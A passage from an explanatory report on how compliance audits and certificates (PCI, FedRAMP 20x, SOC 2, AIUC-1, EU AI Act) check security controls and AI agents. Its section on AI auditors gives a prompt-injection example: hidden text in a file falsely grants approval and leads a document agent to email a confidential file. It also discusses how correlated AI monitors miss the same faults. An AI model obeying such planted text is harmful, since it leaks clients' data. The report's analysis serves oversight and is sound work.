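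The researchers also assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, since banks require one, but could not confirm it. They blamed the flaws on poor scanners or on banks that did not read the reports. Some flaws may instead have appeared after the last quarterly scan, in which case the scan was accurate at the time. The results for the live sites do not distinguish between these explanations.

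The questionnaire does little to fill the gaps. The longest version has 340 questions, and a scanner could verify the answers to only 31 of them. For the rest, a small shop's bank mostly has to trust the shop's answers.

The council told the researchers that it keeps changing its own test site so that scanning companies cannot learn the answers, and that it warns or removes companies after feedback from customers. But a shop that passes too easily has little reason to complain, which is an example of a wider problem with assessors' incentives. The study shows that certificates can be wrong, but it did not measure thefts, so it cannot show how much harm results.

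### Automated evidence and FedRAMP 20x

One response to drift is to have software collect the evidence. It connects to a company's cloud accounts, reads the settings on a schedule, compares them with the required values and stores the results for the auditor. This does not guarantee that the evidence is genuine. Oliver reports in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that an anonymous author has accused the compliance start-up Delve of supplying pre-written evidence, which Delve disputes.

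The American government is trying automated checks on a large scale. In March 2025 FedRAMP announced 20x, a faster way to vet cloud services for federal agencies that relies more on these checks than on long written descriptions.

Frequent checks greatly reduce staleness. In the second pilot, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required companies to check their automated systems at least every three or seven days, depending on the security level. If a setting switches off at a random moment and stays off, a check every three days finds it after a day and a half on average, compared with about a month and a half for a quarterly check. FedRAMP's review of the pilot (2026) lists "no more racing to complete paperwork just before an audit" among companies' reactions. If companies used to do this, their old evidence probably showed them at their best.

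The pilot rules also addressed some other causes of drift. Assessors could rely on screenshots only to judge the process that produced them, and they had to check whether the automated tests covered every system on the company's list. This check matters because a tool can lose its connection to an account and keep displaying the last good result. Companies also had to treat a failure of the checking process itself as a vulnerability.

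FedRAMP kept much of this in the permanent rules it released in June 2026. A new applicant's evidence must show the state of the service within the previous seven days (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* treats an out-of-date description of a control as a vulnerability that the company must fix, like a software flaw. Assessors must test whether each measure has its intended effect, and not "simply review documentation or screenshots".

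Automation helps less when the measure is badly chosen. Suppose the imaginary firm set up software to check every three days that its latest access review had a signature. The software would record about 120 passes a year, and all 20 unnecessary permissions would remain. The evidence would always be up to date and would look more impressive than four signed lists.

The 20x process could encourage this mistake. It measures companies against "key security indicators", and more than half of those in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) call for something to be "persistently reviewed", including executives' support for security. A company can review something constantly without improving it. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) describes how the programme cut the indicators from 60 to 46 and rewrote them as outcomes, but many of the changes were only grammatical. For example, an instruction to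 "securely manage" accounts became a statement that accounts "are securely managed", with no explanation in either version of how to tell whether they are.

Some indicators do describe a result that an assessor can test. One requires that each user or device can reach only the resources it needs, so four signed lists would not meet it. Another limits the permissions of accounts that no person uses, which would include an agent's account. The American tax standard discussed earlier had no such limit for machines.

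Much therefore depends on how thoroughly assessors test. FedRAMP reported that assessors in the second pilot were unsure how deeply and broadly to test. Reviews went faster when companies clearly defined what would count as a failure and when assessors read the code behind the automated checks. Both practices would also help expose a check that only looks for a signature.

FedRAMP's 20x programme is still new. *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that the first pilot, from April to September 2025, received 26 complete submissions and that FedRAMP reviewed 13 of them in that time. The submissions ranged in quality from extremely high to "terribly confusing", and no participant wanted to reuse an existing assessment such as SOC 2. The second pilot, from November 2025 to March 2026, received 14 qualifying submissions. Applications under the permanent rules opened in August 2026, and FedRAMP will stop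 accepting new submissions under the old process in June 2027, according to MeriTalk.

Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that by 3 November 2026 the AI search company Perplexity had become the first to earn a full Class C certification, which is close to the old "moderate" level. The other seven full certifications were at the entry-level Class A, where FedRAMP makes its own yearly independent assessment optional and relies on another security framework. Nearly 100 more products were in the process, including some from Anthropic, and other AI products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, held certifications from the pilots.

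In its reviews of the two pilots, FedRAMP describes greater confidence and better security but gives no incident figures. Services certified under the old and new processes will be in use at the same time for a while, so FedRAMP could compare their incidents. But companies chose which process to use, so the comparison would have the same selection problem as the studies of other certificates.

A firm can use automation well before those results arrive. For the document agent, software could try every day to send a harmless attachment from the agent's account to a test address without an approval, and raise an alarm if the attachment arrived. That would test the gateway itself and not just its settings. The firm would have to add a test for each new route out, such as the calendar invitations, and would still need another way to check whether the people who approve emails read them.

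## Whether the auditor has reason to find the fault

An auditor may know how to test a control and still have little reason to do it well. In all four schemes described earlier, the organisation under audit chooses and pays its assessor. Thorough testing takes the assessor time, and an unwelcome finding may lead the client to choose a different assessor.

Suppose an auditor charges a firm $10,000 a year and could keep it as a client for five more years. The auditor discovers that the firm's document agent can send attachments without approval. If reporting this creates a 40% chance that the firm will switch auditors, the auditor loses an expected $20,000 in fees (0.4 × 5 × $10,000) by reporting it. If the chance of being caught keeping quiet is 1%, the penalty would have to exceed $2 million for reporting to be more profitable.

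These numbers are invented, and many auditors are honest at their own expense. But an auditor can please a client without lying, by drawing a smaller sample, accepting a screenshot as evidence or describing the problem as minor.

Customers could counter this pressure by reading audit reports closely and avoiding suppliers with lenient auditors. But many buyers only need the report on file, as discussed earlier, and the people whose data the supplier holds never see it. In *Nobody Trusts the Security Questionnaire. We Rely on It Anyway*, Sridhar (2026) similarly argues that when suppliers fill in questionnaires about their own security, the senders distrust the answers and the buyers accept them anyway.

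### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The clearest test of whether an auditor's incentives affect outcomes comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports the readings to the state regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. The low price suggests that auditors often skipped some measurements and made up the readings.

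Working with the regulator, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
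- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The other 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some of these plants without warning the auditors. The published estimates imply these results:

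| Readings above the legal limit | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| According to the re-check | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Missing from the auditor's report | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors hired by the plants reported at most about 35% of violations, compared with about 86% under the new rules.

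Readings in the old reports also clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a plant looks legal but not implausibly clean. Only 19% of the re-check readings fell in that range.

Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so the new rules did not simply attract more honest auditors.

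About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. They give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real, but the true effect could be fairly small.

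The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Nearly all the improvement was at the dirtiest plants, which cut their pollution but seem to have stayed above the limit. The regulator's penalties explain this, because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power more than 70% of the time. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

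So honest audits reduced harm where somebody was likely to act on them. SOC 2 has no regulator to do this, so customers would have to demand repairs or go elsewhere. If they accept every report whatever it contains, a more honest auditor may change very little. The experiment also shows a weakness of pass-or-fail certificates. Pollution fell, but anyone who counted only the plants' compliance would have concluded that the reform had failed.

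Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests this pay helped. The researchers doubt that higher pay would have worked without the re-checks, since auditors could simply have kept the extra money. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer one auditors might start to collude with the people who re-check them. The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

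### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

A lenient certifier may also attract the wrong applicants. Suppose a seal for online shops costs $5,000 a year. A well-known, honest shop might gain only $2,000 from it, because customers already trust the shop, while a dishonest one might gain $20,000. If both can pass the check, only the dishonest shop has a financial reason to apply. This is *adverse selection*, which can occur when buyers can't see quality and an offer attracts mostly the sellers they would want to avoid. It is the reverse of the selection effect described earlier, where careful organisations seek certificates.

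Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, looked for this among about half a million popular websites. Some displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known privacy certifier, or from BBBOnLine, a smaller competitor. Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each site a fresh email address, counted the junk mail that followed, and checked the site's downloads for spyware.

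| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal is good news about a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

For TRUSTe, the first probability was 0.17% and the second 0.38%. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal. The difference remained after Edelman adjusted for the site's popularity and type. It also remained among sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

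TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn a certificate and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's figures, because a site can change its privacy policy and still send junk mail. TRUSTe's rules let a site send hundreds of emails a week to people who signed up, so part of the problem was that the seal covered less than visitors probably thought. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and another measure of trustworthiness might have given a different result.

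Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that a certifier is unlikely to set tough rules when it earns money for every certificate and nothing for a rejection. TRUSTe's enforcement record supports this account better than it supports TRUSTe's reply. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. One count found that it had revoked two certificates in ten years.

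BBBOnLine checked applicants in more detail, while TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' own assessments. This might explain BBBOnLine's better result, but the evidence is weak. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the ordinary rate of 2.5%, and the difference could be luck. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, those it certified did somewhat worse than others, though the difference was not statistically significant. The stricter process was also slow, and BBBOnLine later closed it to new applicants.

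Edelman suggests that the seal survived after becoming a bad sign because visitors learn slowly. TRUSTe's first members were respected companies, and later members benefited from the reputation they had given the seal. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. These figures are approximate because Edelman judged the earlier members by how they behaved in 2006. The same could happen with a new certificate for AI agents, so good results among its first holders might be weak evidence about later ones.

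### The accusations against Delve

Delve sells software that prepares companies for SOC 2 and other audits. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

In March 2026 an anonymous author who claimed to work for one of Delve's customers published an article about the company, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026). It alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had examined the evidence, that it produced identical reports for its clients, and that the audit firms signed them without checking. It also alleged that Delve's software came with evidence already filled in, including minutes of board meetings that never happened. If Delve did write the auditors' conclusions, this broke the basic rule that an auditor must design the tests and judge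 the results independently.

Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the article compared leaked SOC 2 reports, all of which described the effectiveness of one security procedure in identical words. Delve replied on 20 March that overlap is normal because most compliance platforms let customers adopt a fixed set of controls based on common standards. It called its templates "starting points only" and said customers were responsible for reviewing and changing them. Its leaders described the affair as a coordinated malicious attack, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's news site.

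Identical wording does not settle the matter. If two firms have the same approval step and an auditor finds it working at both, the same sentence can be true of both. A report would be much more incriminating if it described a test of a control the firm did not have, or if its conclusions were written before the evidence was collected. The auditors' working papers could show whether either happened.

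DeepDelver also says that Delve cut its offer from $15,000 to $6,000 once the customer mentioned a competitor, and that the lower price included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour test by friendly hackers. Even at $30 an hour, the hackers alone would use up the $6,000, leaving nothing for the two audits. In Gujarat, a price below the cost of the work was a sign that auditors were not doing it. But a start-up with investors' money may sell at a loss to win customers, and the figures come from one anonymous source.

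DeepDelver admits that the author's own company, a Delve customer, adopted Delve's standard policies although it knew they were inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. If so, the customer also wanted a quick, clean report. The people with a reason to object were the customer's own clients, who had no part in the audit.

Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, has since asked it to leave. Hills's *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* reports that Y Combinator's chief executive confirmed the request and said trust had broken down. It describes the allegations as still contested. The decision shows that Y Combinator lost confidence in Delve, but not that any particular audit report was false. There appears to be no public criminal charge, lawsuit or court ruling over the allegations.

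LiteLLM, a Delve customer that makes software for connecting applications to AI models, suffered a security compromise. The compromise is not evidence that LiteLLM's audit was false or that a better audit would have prevented it. To link the compromise to the audit, someone would have to identify the control that failed and show that a proper audit would have led LiteLLM to fix it in time.

### When the auditor is also an AI agent

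Firms have begun to use AI agents as auditors, partly because an agent can check every transaction rather than a sample. An agent has no career or fee at stake, but the company that sells it can lose business, and the firm under audit may choose the agent's model and instructions.

An AI auditor can also fail without any conflict of interest. Suppose a file in the document agent's folder contains hidden text saying that a certain recipient has advance approval. The agent acts on this and emails that recipient a confidential file. A second agent that then reviews the email may well make the same mistake if it runs on the same model and reads the same text.

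Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose a way to grade this kind of independence. Their protocol, first published in September 2026 and since revised, gives an audit three separate grades from 0 to 3:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor runs on | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The agent itself |
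| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, or shared tools or hosting | The operator or the provider |
| 2 | An outside firm that the organisation pays | A different model family, vendor and tools | The provider, but only while creating the record |
| 3 | A regulator or other third party appoints and pays the auditor | No shared AI component, with fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

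The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If the document agent's firm hired an outside auditor who used the agent's model to read the agent's own log, the grades would be 2, 0 and 0, so the overall grade would be 0. If the auditor cannot find out which model the agent runs on, the second grade can be no higher than 1.

To show why a shared model matters, Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey research. Suppose *n* agents review the same work, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one agent's misses give no information about another's, and 1 if they always miss the same faults. If each agent misses a fault with probability *p*, the share of agents that miss it has a variance of

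*p*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] ÷ *n*

For independent agents, ρ is 0 and the bracket disappears. The effective number of opinions is the number of independent agents that would give the same variance:

*n*_eff = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

Two agents with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 2 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.33, independent opinions. A hundred such agents are equivalent to 1.98, and adding more can't raise the total above two.

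If two agents each miss a fault with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, they both miss it with probability *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). When each agent misses 10% of faults, they both miss 1% of faults if their misses are independent and 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5. With that correlation, the second agent catches 45% of the faults the first one missed, instead of 90%.

The correlation of 0.5 is only an example, since nobody has yet measured it for agents that audit other agents. The closest measurement comes from another study that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.44, so buying the second agent from another vendor may help less than a firm expects. But those judges scored pieces of text, and the correlation may be different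 for audits.

The limit of two opinions applies to the average of the agents' answers. If one alarm is enough to start an investigation, the group fails only when every agent misses the fault, and the correlation between pairs does not determine how often that happens. With a 10% miss rate and a correlation of 0.44, nine agents might all miss 4.6% of faults or only 0.9%, depending on whether there are some faults that no agent can detect. Adding agents might therefore help a great deal or hardly at all, and a firm would have to test at least three together to start to find out which.

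Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how different audits would perform. In their worst case, an outside firm that uses the agent's own model would find and report 8.9% of the faults the agent missed. An internal team with a different model and better evidence would report 51.6%. They chose the inputs themselves and warn against treating the results as real detection rates. The comparison reasonably supports the claim that outside auditors are not enough, but the percentages themselves mean little.

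They assume that an outside firm paid by the organisation under audit reports 90% of the faults it catches, and that an auditor appointed by a third party reports all of them. The 90% figure looks too high in light of the Gujarat experiment, where auditors hired by the plants reported at most 35% of violations and auditors assigned by the researchers reported 86%. The comparison is rough, because the auditors hired by the plants may not have measured everything and so may have missed some violations. Still, the protocol's calculations probably understate the benefit of changing who hires the auditor.

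Some controls do not need an AI auditor. A short program can compare the mail gateway's deliveries with the authorisation server's approvals and list every email that lacks one. It would have found the document agent's email to the press, and hidden text in a file could not have changed the result. AI auditors are more useful for questions of judgement, such as whether an approved recipient had a legitimate reason to receive the file.

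### Giving auditors a reason to look

Accreditation, in which an outside body licenses the auditors, is the most common answer to these problems. It can keep out unqualified auditors, but it does little about qualified ones who have no reason to be strict. Auditors in Gujarat already had to renew their licence every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose the licence for a false report. They still hid most violations. The payment card industry's council also tested and approved scanning companies, and some of those companies passed the deliberately broken shop described earlier.

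The accreditation rules for AI are also incomplete. ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard, requires organisations that certify AI management systems to be impartial. As Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, it does not address whether the auditor's AI tools share a model with the system being audited.

Central quality review goes further by examining the auditors' work. Since 2002 American law has put the auditors of public companies under a separate non-profit body, which decides who may audit, investigates auditors and fines them. HITRUST also reviews its assessors' work, although its breach rate cannot show whether this helps. A reviewer who reads only the auditor's file can notice that a test is missing, but not that a plausible result was made up. Reviewers may also neglect new tools. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a British regulator's review of the country's six largest audit firms, which found that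 none formally monitored how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes. TRUSTe's terms told users not to rely on its certificates, so it could largely ignore the consequences of its mistakes. Liability would give certifiers a reason to be careful even if nobody read their reports. But lawsuits against credit-rating agencies and financial auditors over similar mistakes have had mixed results. Liability also works poorly when mistakes are unlikely to be discovered. The auditor in the opening example would need to expect a loss of more than $2 million, and a small audit firm may not have that much to lose.

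Random re-checks solve this problem by making discovery more likely. If the chance of discovery rises from 1% to 20%, the penalty needed to make honesty more profitable falls from $2 million to $100,000. For SOC 2, the accountants' institute could send a second auditor, not chosen by the company, to repeat some of the tests at a random fifth of audited companies. This would be harder than measuring waste water again, because the second auditor would need access to private systems, and a control may have changed since the first audit. The institute would also have to pay for the visits, perhaps through a small charge on every audit.

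Agents make re-checks easier because a tester can plant faults. Before an audit, an insurer or a large customer could arrange for the document agent to send 20 harmless attachments to test addresses without approval. If the auditor reports 12 of them, it found 60%. The tester should also include some periods without faults and count the false alarms, since an auditor could find all 20 by flagging every email. This works for both human and AI auditors, as long as nobody at the firm tells the auditor which emails were planted.

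## What laws, standards and certificates ask of AI agents

Even a strict auditor can examine only the evidence that exists, and operators mostly produce what they are required to. These requirements call for five kinds of evidence. For the document agent, the text of P-7 is a document, the switch that turns on the approval step is a setting, and the record of each email is a log. A test result could be that the gateway refused 18 of the 20 unapproved emails a tester tried to send. The number of clients whose files reached the wrong person is an incident outcome. Documents and settings describe how the agent should behave, and logs and tests record how it did behave, but only incident outcomes measure harm.

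Most requirements written with agents in mind are still voluntary standards or unfinished drafts. The European Union has passed the most important law, but the law's duties on logs and oversight do not apply until December 2027.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must serve three purposes, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* quotes from the Act: helping to identify situations where the system may be dangerous or has changed substantially, helping the *provider* (the company that developed the system) monitor it after sale, and helping the *deployer* (the organisation that uses it) monitor it in operation.

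Article 12 therefore mainly requires a product to have a logging feature. The Act lists the fields to log only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must show when each use took place, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. Providers of all other high-risk systems have to work out which events are relevant.

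Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", as quoted by Mishcon de Reya. A firm that rents an agent may control very few of these logs. The provider has a matching duty for the logs it controls, so the records should exist, but the firm may have to ask the provider for them.

Six months is also a short time to keep logs, given the audits described earlier. If a firm deletes its logs after six months, an auditor who arrives at the end of the year will find none from the first half. The firm also couldn't trace an email that a client complains about eight months after it was sent.

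Article 14 separately requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign this oversight to competent people, monitor the system, and tell providers and authorities about risks and incidents. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams often offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would show who the reviewer is, when that person must step in, what they have the power to do, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

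These duties were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July 2026. The new date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act is 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, machinery and toys, the date is 2 August 2028.

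The document agent probably falls outside the high-risk category, because summarising and emailing a client's files is not on either list. If the firm told the same agent to rank job applications, the agent would almost certainly be high-risk, even though it would have the same tools and could make the same mistake with an attachment. The duty to keep logs depends on the agent's purpose, which is a poor guide to how much damage it can do by email.

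Two technical standards may settle which events a system should log. Zhao reports that in September 2026 the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage and the European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. Operators can already get software that assembles an "Article 12 evidence pack". The instructions for one such product, Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, list a ten-year retention period for high-risk logs, but the Act's ten-year period applies to a provider's technical documentation, and its minimum for logs is six months.

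### A hiring law already in force

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has regulated automated tools that substantially help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must notify candidates, have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, and publish a summary of the results. The law could cover an agent that screens applications, although it was not written for agents.

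The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low ratio and still comply.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). The other employers may not have broken the law, because an employer that uses no tool covered by the law has nothing to publish, and employers have wide discretion to decide that their tool does not "substantially" help with decisions. Someone who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

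Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold for spotting discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have decided that the law did not apply to them and published no audit.

The city department that enforces the law relied mainly on complaints. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller found that the department had received only two in two years. When state auditors phoned the city's helpline about such tools, staff failed to direct 75% of the calls correctly. The department had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

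A rejected candidate rarely knows that software made the decision, so complaints are a poor way to find violations. Likewise, a client would rarely know that an agent had sent their file to a stranger. Neither review measured whether hiring became less biased, so Local Law 144 is evidence of how an audit requirement can fail to produce audits, but not of whether audits reduce bias.

### ISO/IEC 42001

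ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the approach of ISO/IEC 27001 to AI. To be certified, an organisation must write an AI policy, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, and choose controls from a list of 38, giving reasons for any it leaves out. One control requires event logs while a system is in use and lets the organisation decide whether to keep them at other stages of the system's life.

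Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate covers the organisation's management system rather than the behaviour of any agent. The owner of the document agent could therefore have a good risk assessment process, get certified, and still decide through that process to let the agent write to any address. Most of the evidence for certification would be documents.

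### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a voluntary standard for agents themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in 2025. The version of 15 July 2026, reproduced in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, has 51 active requirements covering data, security, safety, reliability, accountability and misuse.

The most useful difference from ISO/IEC 42001 is that six of the requirements call for outside testers to examine the agent, typically every three months. The testers try to manipulate the agent with hostile inputs and check whether it gives harmful, off-topic or invented answers, or uses its tools to take unauthorized actions. For the document agent, such actions could include sending the unapproved test email described earlier.

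The logging requirement is less demanding. AIUC divides controls into "shoulds", which form the core of a requirement, and "mays", which are supplementary:

| Subject | Core | Supplementary |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Inputs, processing steps and outputs; secure storage | Full chains of actions, including tool settings and approvals |
| Protection of logs | Access limits and a retention period | Safeguards that reveal altered or missing entries |
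| Use of tools | Approved tools only, limits on rates or transactions, tracking of calls | A person's approval for sensitive actions |

An agent could therefore earn the certificate without anyone approving its emails. Some entire requirements are also optional, including the one for mechanisms that let users pause or stop the agent. This flexibility is reasonable for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, but it means buyers cannot assume that a certified agent has an approval step.

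The core evidence can also be weak. The myctrl.tools guide *Log model activity*, written for an earlier version of the standard, lists screenshots of logging code, settings or sample entries as typical evidence for the logging requirement. Assessors check that requirement once a year, and a screenshot shows little about the rest of the year.

Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC warns that certificates and tests of an underlying model do not show that a particular deployment is set up properly. A bank that buys a certified agent and connects it to its payment system needs to test that connection itself.

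### Certification with insurance attached

AIUC also sells insurance for agents. This is meant to give it a reason to certify carefully, because an insurer has to pay when a client it passed has an incident, while an ordinary auditor loses little. In Fortune (2025), AIUC's founders compare the plan with fire insurance, which encouraged safety testing of electrical appliances, and with car insurers' crash tests.

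According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), the first policy went to ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices. Established insurers back the policy, which covers financial losses from an agent's false statements and data leaks. A similar policy might cover losses from the document agent's email to the press if the email leaked a client's data.

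The incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Suppose certifying a weak agent earns AIUC $40,000 and adds $200,000 to expected claims. If AIUC pays all the claims, it loses $160,000. If its partners pay 90%, AIUC pays only $20,000 in claims and gains $20,000 overall. The partners would then have the stronger reason to check the agent, and they could stop working with AIUC if claims were high. But they would need enough claims to notice the problem, and agent insurance is new.

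Insurance is also optional. *New Framework Support* (2026), an announcement from the compliance software company Drata, describes the standard as something customers can pair with insurance. AIUC has no claims to pay if a certified agent is uninsured, and an insurer doesn't bear losses that its policy excludes.

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this arrangement with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose customers paid for their own ratings. Separate audit firms, such as Schellman and the British standards company BSI, examine the operational controls, but the vendor chooses among them. AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest in this kind of assurance and says certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement.

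Certification can be quick. ElevenLabs says agents built on its platform may already meet up to 75% of the requirements, and AiNews reports that an agent that answers questions about property earned its certificate in four weeks. An assessor cannot see in four weeks how a control works over six months, so an early certificate is closer to a SOC 2 Type 1 report than to a Type 2. The quarterly tests that follow matter more, and buyers should ask for the latest results.

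Nobody appears to have published a comparison of incidents between certified and uncertified agents, under AIUC-1 or any other scheme. AIUC could eventually help provide one, because insurers see claims. If 2% of uncertified agents led to a claim each year and certification halved that rate, a study would need about 2,300 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. The two groups would also have to do similar work, since a payment agent can lose more money than one that books meetings.

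### Drafts

The American standards agency NIST has published two relevant drafts for comment, and both would be voluntary even when final. The first, AI 300-1, came out in July 2026 and provides templates for publicly documenting datasets and models. Zhao notes that the draft leaves whole AI systems to future work, so the templates have no field for an approval step. A company could fill them in for the document agent's model without mentioning that the agent can send email.

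The second, AI 200-2, came out in August and is about evaluating AI systems. It warns that benchmarks often measure a stand-in for what people care about. Zhao gives an example from CatchBench, a benchmark that tests whether software can spot agents with more permissions than they need. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms, one set of rules scored 0.654, only slightly more than the 0.601 scored by flagging every agent. In one part of the benchmark, a rule based only on the order in which a file listed the permissions got a perfect score. A vendor that reports a test result should therefore also report how well a trivial method does on the same test.

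A third draft comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, set out how agents could prove their identity and get permission to act. An IETF working group adopted the proposal and in September 2026 replaced it with a draft called AIMS. In the July text from the IETF (2026), an audit log must record at least:

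- the agent's verified identity
- the person or system it acts for, if any
- the tool or resource it uses
- the action it requests and whether the system allowed it
- the time and an identifier that links related records
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access or other remedy, and the cause

AIMS keeps these seven items. Zhao points out that they omit the details that determine what an action does, such as an email's recipient. The document agent's log could contain everything on the list and still not show that a file went to the press. AIMS also leaves each organisation to define what counts as compliance. The word "must" in such a draft applies only to software that claims to follow it and creates no legal duty.

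Other proposals for agent logs include more information. A separate early IETF draft would link each action to the user's intent and the chain of delegation behind it. NHIMG's *What should a minimum audit record include for delegated agent actions?* recommends 16 fields, including the version of the policy the system applied. An operator that builds its logs around one proposal may have to change them when a standard is final.

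Auditability has broad support as a general principle. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al.) lists it among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, along with giving an agent as little access as possible and being able to interrupt it. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of leading AI companies. The document states expert opinion and is not binding. It also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them.

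Sorted by the kind of evidence, the main texts look like this:

| Text | Status, December 2026 | Documents and settings | Logs | Test results | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
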